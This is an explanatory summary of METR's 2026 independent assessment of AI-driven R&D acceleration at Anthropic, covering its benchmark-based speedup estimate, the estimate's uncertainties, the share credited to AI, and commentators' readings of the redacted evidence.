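METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether better models are speeding up the development of later ones. METR's staff spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main measurement was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

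The figure measures how fast the company's models improve, so developers can't inflate it by splitting up pull requests. But it still depends on benchmarks, and METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how well the findings apply to more complex work. If models are improving faster on checkable tasks than on work like Epoch's, the assessment overstates how quickly they are becoming useful in general.

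The estimate also varies with the analysis, from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate. Including models from all developers gives 1.4 times. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the growth since then, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration and is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain it. If progress sped up by 0.9 times the old rate, AI would account for about 0.7 of that 0.9, and progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. The 80 percent is a judgment rather than a measurement because Anthropic has no comparison group of researchers working without AI.

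Outsiders can't check most of the case because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR considered most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence, but METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz explains that the scores of public models alone could also fit a single jump followed by the old rate of progress, and that unreleased internal models rule this out.

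Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a lower speedup for the year, of 1.15 to 1.3 times. By contrast, the forecasters for METR's 2025 trial had been too optimistic.
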